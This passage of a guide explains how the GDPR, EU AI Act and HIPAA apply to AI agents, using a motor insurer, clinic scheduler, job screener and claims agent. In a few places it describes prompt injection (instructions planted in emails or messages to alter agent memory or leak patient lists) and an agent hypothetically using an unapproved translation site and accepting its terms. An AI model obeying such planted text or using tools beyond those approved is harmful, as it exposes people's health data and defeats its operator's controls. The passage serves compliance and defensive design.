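Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing and the ability to restore data. It doesn't prescribe particular controls for agents, but the AEPD's guide recommends many of the controls described earlier, including sandboxes, limits on tool arguments and separate identities.

The guide also adopts the Rule of Two as a minimum and counts both sending a reply and changing an agent's long-term memory as actions. Keller's claims handler approves the reply, but no one approves the memory note. Limiting the note to fixed fields, such as a preferred contact method, makes it much harder for an attacker to plant instructions in the agent's memory through an email.

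Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to its supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Accidental loss or destruction counts as a breach, so the duty to report could apply if an agent wiped the claims database, even if no attacker was involved.

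The breach report should state roughly how many people and records are affected, and the insurer can add details later. The insurer can get these numbers from an action log organised by claim number. It also needs to give its suppliers a contact point that someone monitors at weekends. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat in a mailbox for almost 36 hours, which would be almost half of the GDPR's 72-hour reporting period if that period began when the email arrived.

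In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, requiring notice to the authority only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The proposal has no effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it and the new rules start to apply. The insurer should plan for 72 hours unless it has confirmed that a change is in force.

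### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written risk review, before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The AEPD says that using an agent doesn't automatically require one, because the need depends on the task and the type of agent. The insurer needs one because Article 35 specifically includes large-scale use of health data. German authorities also list the use of AI to manage interactions with people or evaluate them as processing that requires an assessment.

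The assessment has to describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures to address those risks. The data map supplies most of the description. For each row, reviewers can ask whether the insurer needs the copy before they consider how to protect it. In this example, the insurer would remove the free-text memory and the message text in monitoring alerts because it doesn't need them.

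The AEPD distinguishes risks from effects that are certain to occur. A leak of Keller's letter is a risk, so reviewers estimate its likelihood and severity. Logging everything that claims handlers type affects those employees every day, even if nothing goes wrong. The insurer has to justify that logging as proportionate or change the design, however unlikely a leak is.

If the remaining risk is high, Article 36 requires the insurer to consult its supervisory authority before starting. The insurer must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when it adds a tool or moves to another model. If there are new recipients, countries or retention periods, it must also update its formal record of processing and the privacy notices it gives customers.

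Regulators are still working out what they expect from such reviews. The ICO's *Next steps*, another chapter of the January report, tells readers not to treat the report as guidance. The ICO's call for evidence, which ran from 8 October to 20 November, will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The call contains 30 requests for evidence, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). They cover how companies keep users' sessions apart, how they make logs tamper-evident, and what developers should tell customers about controller and processor roles. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an advertising report published on 13 November, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

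The requests suggest that an insurer able to show its data map, its tool rules and a sample of its action log will be better placed than one with only a policy document.

### Where the data is and whose courts can reach it

A supplier's promise to keep data "in Europe" may cover only storage. The model may run elsewhere, and a court in yet another country may have power over the company that runs it.

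Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs models for other companies, has offered an option that keeps stored data in the customer's chosen region but may process prompts in another region when demand is high. People can also process data from abroad by reading it remotely. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data that TikTok said it stored elsewhere. The regulator treated this access as a transfer to China. The insurer therefore has to ask where the model provider's support engineers work, as well as where its servers are.

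The location of data does not necessarily determine which government can compel access to it. In 2013, US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft challenged the warrant and won on appeal in 2016, but in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French data to US authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened.

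Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although the transfer may have another legal ground. The provider may therefore face conflicting duties under the order and the GDPR.

| Arrangement for the insurer's model | Where prompts are stored | Where the model runs | Courts with power over the model's operator |
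|---|---|---|---|
| US provider, US region | US | US | US |
| US provider, Frankfurt region with overflow | Germany | Germany or another region | US and German |
| US provider, Frankfurt only, zero retention | Nowhere after the answer | Germany | US and German, but with little stored data to obtain |
| Model on the insurer's own servers | Germany | Germany | German |

The last arrangement gives the insurer the most control, but the insurer would have to buy and maintain the hardware and could use only models that developers let customers run themselves. Moving the US provider's model to Frankfurt with zero retention is cheaper and removes most of the exposure, although some legal risk remains.

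### Legal routes for sending data abroad

Articles 44 to 49 restrict transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough. Its July 2023 decision for the US covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The insurer has to check whether the model provider and any US subcontractors are on the framework's public list.

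The Court of Justice struck down both earlier EU–US data-transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the current arrangement by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. The insurer should confirm that the arrangement is still in force on the day it approves the agent, and name someone to follow the appeal.

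Without an adequacy decision, the insurer could use standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission. Since the 2020 judgment, it must assess whether the other country's laws would undermine those clauses, and add safeguards if they would. Encryption is the usual safeguard, but an ordinary hosted model has to process readable text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in 2021 that it could not envisage an effective technical measure when a cloud provider needs readable data and the other country's public authorities have excessive powers.

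The clauses are therefore a weaker fallback for a language model than for an encrypted archive. The exceptions in Article 49, such as explicit consent, suit occasional transfers better than a system that sends every claim abroad. The AEPD says an organisation without adequate transfer guarantees should consider redesigning its agent or choosing a different type. The insurer could prepare by testing a second model in the EU before it needs one, though it would have to check its prompts and error rates on both models.

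### Tools that nobody put on the map

The map describes the agent that the insurer reviewed. Suppose a later claim includes a doctor's letter in Hungarian, which the approved translation service doesn't cover. If the agent can search for tools at run time, it might find a free translation website and paste the letter into it. The website then becomes a recipient of health data, with no contract, no known retention period and no legal basis for any transfer. The insurer's processing record and privacy notice are now wrong, and a good translation may keep anyone from noticing.

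The AEPD warns that an agent could also give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf in exchange for access to a service. If the translation website asks visitors to accept its terms, the agent might accept them, and they might let the website reuse the text.

Employees can also make the map inaccurate. The AEPD describes staff using simple tools to build agents outside their organisation's policies, and the ICO is concerned about agents that exist only for a single task. For example, a claims handler who connects a personal AI assistant to the mailbox creates a second set of copies that the reviewers never saw.

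The remedy is a fixed list that ordinary software enforces. The AEPD recommends a catalogue of approved services with their versions and reliability, and a narrower selection for each purpose. In the style of Progent's rules, the insurer's list might include:

```
allow  call_model    when region = "US-East" and overflow = off
allow  repair_price  when fields = (car_model, part)
allow  translate     when region = "Ireland" and language in (EN, FR, PL, TR)
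```

The harness blocks everything that is not on its allowlist, and a network rule stops the agent from contacting other addresses directly. Each line of the allowlist corresponds to a row of the data map, so nobody can add a tool without adding a row and reviewing it. The list should also name the subcontractors each supplier may use.

Software on the insurer's side can check which service the agent contacts and what it sends, but can't detect whether the service passes the data on to another country. Similarly, Copilot's list of approved sites didn't prevent one of those sites from fetching an attacker's address. To track onward transfers, the insurer relies on its Article 28 contracts, audits and advance notice of new subcontractors. If a supplier announces a change that the insurer hasn't reviewed, the insurer can stop the agent from using that supplier by removing one line from the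 list of approved services.

The Hungarian letter then has to wait for a human translator. That is sensible if such letters arrive twice a year, but if they arrive every week, the insurer can review a Hungarian translation service once and add it to the list.

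## Deciding whether an agent's use is regulated: the EU AI Act and HIPAA

The GDPR covers the insurer's agent because the agent handles personal data. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation's duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for, so the same model and tools can face much stricter rules when they rank job applicants than when they book appointments. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, duties depend on who holds the health data and on whose behalf.

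Three hypothetical agents show how the results differ. One schedules clinic visits, one screens job applicants, and one recommends whether to pay a health claim.

### The EU's high-risk test

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 defines. A reviewer can work through the Act in five steps:

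1. Check whether Article 5 bans the use. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.
2. Check whether the agent is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I. Many medical devices do. If so, the agent is high-risk.
3. Compare the agent's intended purpose with Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.
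4. If a use in Annex III matches, check whether one of four exceptions applies. If none does, the agent is high-risk.
5. Check whether the agent profiles people, because a system that does so can't use the exceptions.

The exceptions cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for departures from past decision patterns, and preparatory tasks such as indexing files. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret them narrowly. Sorting applications into fixed categories can qualify, but scoring them or recommending an outcome in an individual case can't. The guidelines will not bind the courts even when final.

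Profiling means automatically evaluating something personal about someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. For example, a shop's agent profiles customers when it predicts what they will buy, but Annex III doesn't include shopping.

The European Commission would judge several agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so dividing the work between them doesn't avoid the rules. Adding a human approver doesn't change the classification either, because the system's purpose stays the same. The approver's role matters only as evidence that the agent's task is procedural or preparatory.

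General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission would look at the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents together. If the provider presents the agent in them as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in one sentence of the terms of service isn't enough to prevent this. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this approach "a very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules.

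A deployer can also become a provider. If a company turns an ordinary office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The company should read the developer's terms before changing the agent's purpose.

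### What a high-risk agent requires, and when

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to trust the output too much. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that this is difficult.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data suits the system's purpose. It must tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The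 insurer's 14-day retention period for prompt logs would probably be too short for a high-risk agent.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to an ordinary private employer that screens applicants. The assessment covers who the system will affect, how it could harm them, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. Since the 2026 amendments, the deployer can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

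None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, days before they were due to start, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Other parts of the Act kept their dates. Slovenia's regulator AKOS points out that these include most transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people.

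| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI (in a milder form since July 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material, and machine-readable marking of output from older generative systems |
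| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system already in use before the duties for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are the exception and must comply by the 2030 deadline. An employer could therefore launch an applicant-screening agent in November 2027 and avoid the new duties as long as it didn't significantly change the design. But few agents stay unchanged for long, and adding a new tool could well be a significant change.

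### Decisions that nobody really reviews

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exemption is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. Decisions based on health data require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

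The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the rule broadly in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would say it hadn't made the decision.

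An agent's recommendation can therefore count as a decision if staff routinely follow it. Human review doesn't affect classification under the AI Act, but it matters under Article 22 of the GDPR, provided the reviewer has the authority and information to reach a different result. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a computer system had marked for refusal. Cigna disputed the report. A review that short would be unlikely to satisfy Article 22.

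### Who must follow HIPAA

HIPAA applies to certain organizations rather than to a list of high-risk uses. These "covered entities" are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data, and healthcare providers that send bills or similar transactions electronically. They must protect health information that identifies a person. This includes appointments, since a visit to a cancer specialist suggests that the patient may have cancer.

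Under HIPAA, a company that handles protected health information on a covered entity's behalf is a business associate. If a clinic's agent sends patients' messages to a hosted model, the model's provider is normally a business associate. The clinic needs a contract with the provider that limits how the provider uses the data, requires safeguards and breach reports, and binds subcontractors to the same terms. HIPAA usually doesn't protect test results that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot herself, because the chatbot's operator isn't working for a covered entity.

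HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires covered entities to make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the information a task needs. The rule doesn't apply when one healthcare provider sends information to another for treatment, but it applies to scheduling and payment. A clinic can enforce it in software by giving a scheduling agent a tool that returns free times and the type of visit, but no medical notes.

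HIPAA's Security Rule also requires an "accurate and thorough" analysis of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. For an agent, the analysis should cover planted instructions as well as stolen passwords and lost backups.

In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule. Among other changes, organisations would have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how health information moves through it, and update both at least once a year. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department has moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the new date is an estimate and the proposal may still change. The existing rule applies in the meantime.

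### Classifying the three agents

The clinic's agent reads patients' messages, checks the doctors' calendars and offers free times. The EU AI Act doesn't ban this use, and an agent that handles only times is not a medical device. Annex III doesn't include booking appointments, so the agent isn't high-risk and the reviewer needn't consider the exceptions. Moving a routine visit from Monday to Tuesday isn't a significant decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. But if a US clinic uses the same agent, HIPAA requires a business associate contract, minimum-necessary limits and a risk analysis. The analysis might consider a message with a hidden instruction telling the agent to send back next week's list of patients.

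The second agent scores 600 job applications, and a recruiter reads the 30 with the highest scores. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers analysing and filtering job applications. Scoring is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and evaluating someone's suitability for a job is profiling, so no exception applies. The agent will be high-risk from 2 December 2027, even though the recruiter chooses whom to hire.

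The recruiter makes a genuine decision about 30 people, but nobody reads the other 570 applications. Those rejections are probably solely automated decisions, so Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to them. European data protection authorities accept that an employer with an exceptionally high number of applications may need automatic sifting before it can offer a contract. This employer has a weak case, because reading the 570 applications at three minutes each would take 28.5 hours, less than a working week. HIPAA wouldn't apply even if the employer were a US hospital, because it excludes employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer.

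The third agent reads a health claim, the doctor's report and the terms of cover, then recommends payment or refusal. In the EU, its classification depends on who uses it. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, including healthcare. Germany's statutory health insurers are public bodies, so the agent would very likely be high-risk if they used it. The European Commission gives a similar example, a system that recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefits. The exception for preparatory tasks doesn't apply, because the agent recommends an outcome in a specific case. It may also be profiling patients by evaluating their health.

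A private insurer's agent may fall outside Annex III. Point 5(a) doesn't apply unless the insurer acts for a public authority, and point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Deciding an individual claim seems to be neither, although a refusal may hurt the patient just as much. Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not the insurer acts for a public authority, if staff routinely follow the agent's recommendation.

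In the US, HIPAA applies to the third agent because a health plan is a covered entity. HIPAA protects the patient's data but doesn't determine whether the insurer may refuse the claim. Other laws may determine that. For example, a California law in force since 2025 requires a licensed professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

| Agent | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | HIPAA, if used in the US |
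|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules clinic visits | Not high-risk | Normally doesn't apply | Applies |
| Screens job applicants | High-risk | Applies to rejections nobody reviews | Doesn't apply |
| Recommends on health claims | High-risk for a public insurer, perhaps not for a private one | Applies if staff routinely follow the agent | Applies |

### How one new tool changes the answer

Each of these results describes an agent with particular tools, data and powers. A single addition can change it.

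| Starting point | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic scheduler | A symptom checker that decides which callers need emergency care | Likely high-risk, as emergency patient triage under point 5(d), and possibly also as a medical device |
| US clinic scheduler | An outside translation service that receives patients' messages | The service becomes a business associate and needs a contract |
| Interview scheduler | A tool that scores CVs | The agent loses its exception and becomes high-risk |
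| Applicant screener | A tool that infers emotions from video interviews | Banned |
| Private insurer's claims agent | A connection that uses claims to set a customer's next premium | High-risk under point 5(c) |

The European Commission accepts that arranging interviews is a procedural task, even when the interview scheduler records requests for a sign language interpreter. But if a developer adds a scoring tool so that the highest-scoring candidates get the first appointments, the agent starts to evaluate candidates. The model and the calendar connection stay the same, and users might not notice a difference.

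Giving an agent new data can matter as much as giving it a new tool. If the clinic gives its scheduler access to medical notes to estimate how long each visit will take, it has to justify that access under HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule. Greater autonomy mainly affects whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the public insurer lets the claims agent refuse claims without staff involvement, the agent's classification under the AI Act stays the same, but the refusals become solely automated decisions.

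The organisation should therefore repeat the review whenever it adds a tool, a data source or a new group of users, changes the agent's purpose, or removes a human approval. A new model or supplier should also trigger a review, because the agent's behaviour or its contracts may change. HIPAA requires organisations to re-evaluate their security when their operations or environment change. An enforced list of approved tools, like the motor insurer's, keeps a developer from skipping the review by accident.

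A short set of questions about purpose, data, recipients and autonomy can identify the changes that need further review, which avoids the delay of reviewing every small change in full. A new colour on the booking page needs no legal review, and a corrected calendar connection may need only a technical test.

### Whether reviews become paperwork

Critics object that reviews like these produce documents without making anyone safer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects instead to the AI Act's burden, arguing that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only gave the EU more time. The high-risk duties have no enforcement record yet, but older rules provide some evidence about what compulsory reviews achieve.

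Much of the evidence supports the critics. The US health department audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017. Only 14% of the covered entities and 17% of the business associates had substantially met their duty to analyse security risks, though they had been required to do so for years. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the audits had checked only 8 of HIPAA's 180 requirements.

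A documented safeguard can satisfy the law without protecting the data. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had a policy of encrypting portable devices and gave its staff the tools to do so. But a stolen laptop and two lost memory sticks, which together held data on about 35,000 people, were not encrypted. The health department penalized the hospital $4.3 million. In 2021 a federal appeals court cancelled the penalty, partly because the rule required a mechanism for encryption and the hospital had one. Software that blocked the copying of patient data to unencrypted devices would have protected those patients.

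Letting companies classify themselves can also make it hard for outsiders to tell who is breaking the rules. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, but employers largely judge for themselves whether a tool is covered. Researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such a tool or might have decided that the law didn't cover it. Providers also assess themselves under the AI Act's exceptions, but they must write down their reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database, so the authorities will at least know which systems to check.

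A review can also stop a bad system. Amsterdam spent years developing a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and tested it for bias during that time. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city then ran a pilot on real applications. The model did no better than caseworkers, and its mistakes still affected some groups more than others, so the city abandoned it. The earlier tests had looked more promising, so a review based on them alone might have approved the model.

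These cases suggest that a review is most useful when it tests the working agent and the reviewers have the power to stop it. For the clinic's scheduler, a tester could send a message with a planted instruction and see whether the agent reveals another patient's appointment. This test takes longer than filling in a form, but reviewers can't copy the result from a template.

### Deploy, restrict, redesign or refuse

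The clinic can deploy its scheduler once the contract is signed, the calendar tool hides medical notes, and the tests have passed. The approval should list the agent's tools and data so a later reviewer can see what has changed.

The employer could restrict the applicant agent to arranging interviews and sorting CVs into a searchable database, both of which the European Commission accepts as exempt. The employer should remove the scoring tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. Recruiters would then have to search and read the applications themselves, so the employer would save much less time than it had hoped.

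The public insurer could redesign the claims agent to summarise medical reports without recommending an outcome. The European Commission treats such a system as exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition matters because a summary that leaves out a symptom can influence the decision as much as a recommendation. Software can require the handler to open the report but can't make them read it. Letting the agent approve claims but never refuse them would protect patients from automated refusals. However, the agent would still be high-risk because point 5(a) also covers granting benefits.

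The employer has to reject the tool that infers emotions from interviews, because no safeguard makes it legal. Reviewers should also reject a lawful agent when nobody can provide what its safe use requires. For example, if the insurer wants its agent to deny claims by itself but has no staff to hear patients' objections, it should keep its existing process until it has hired them.
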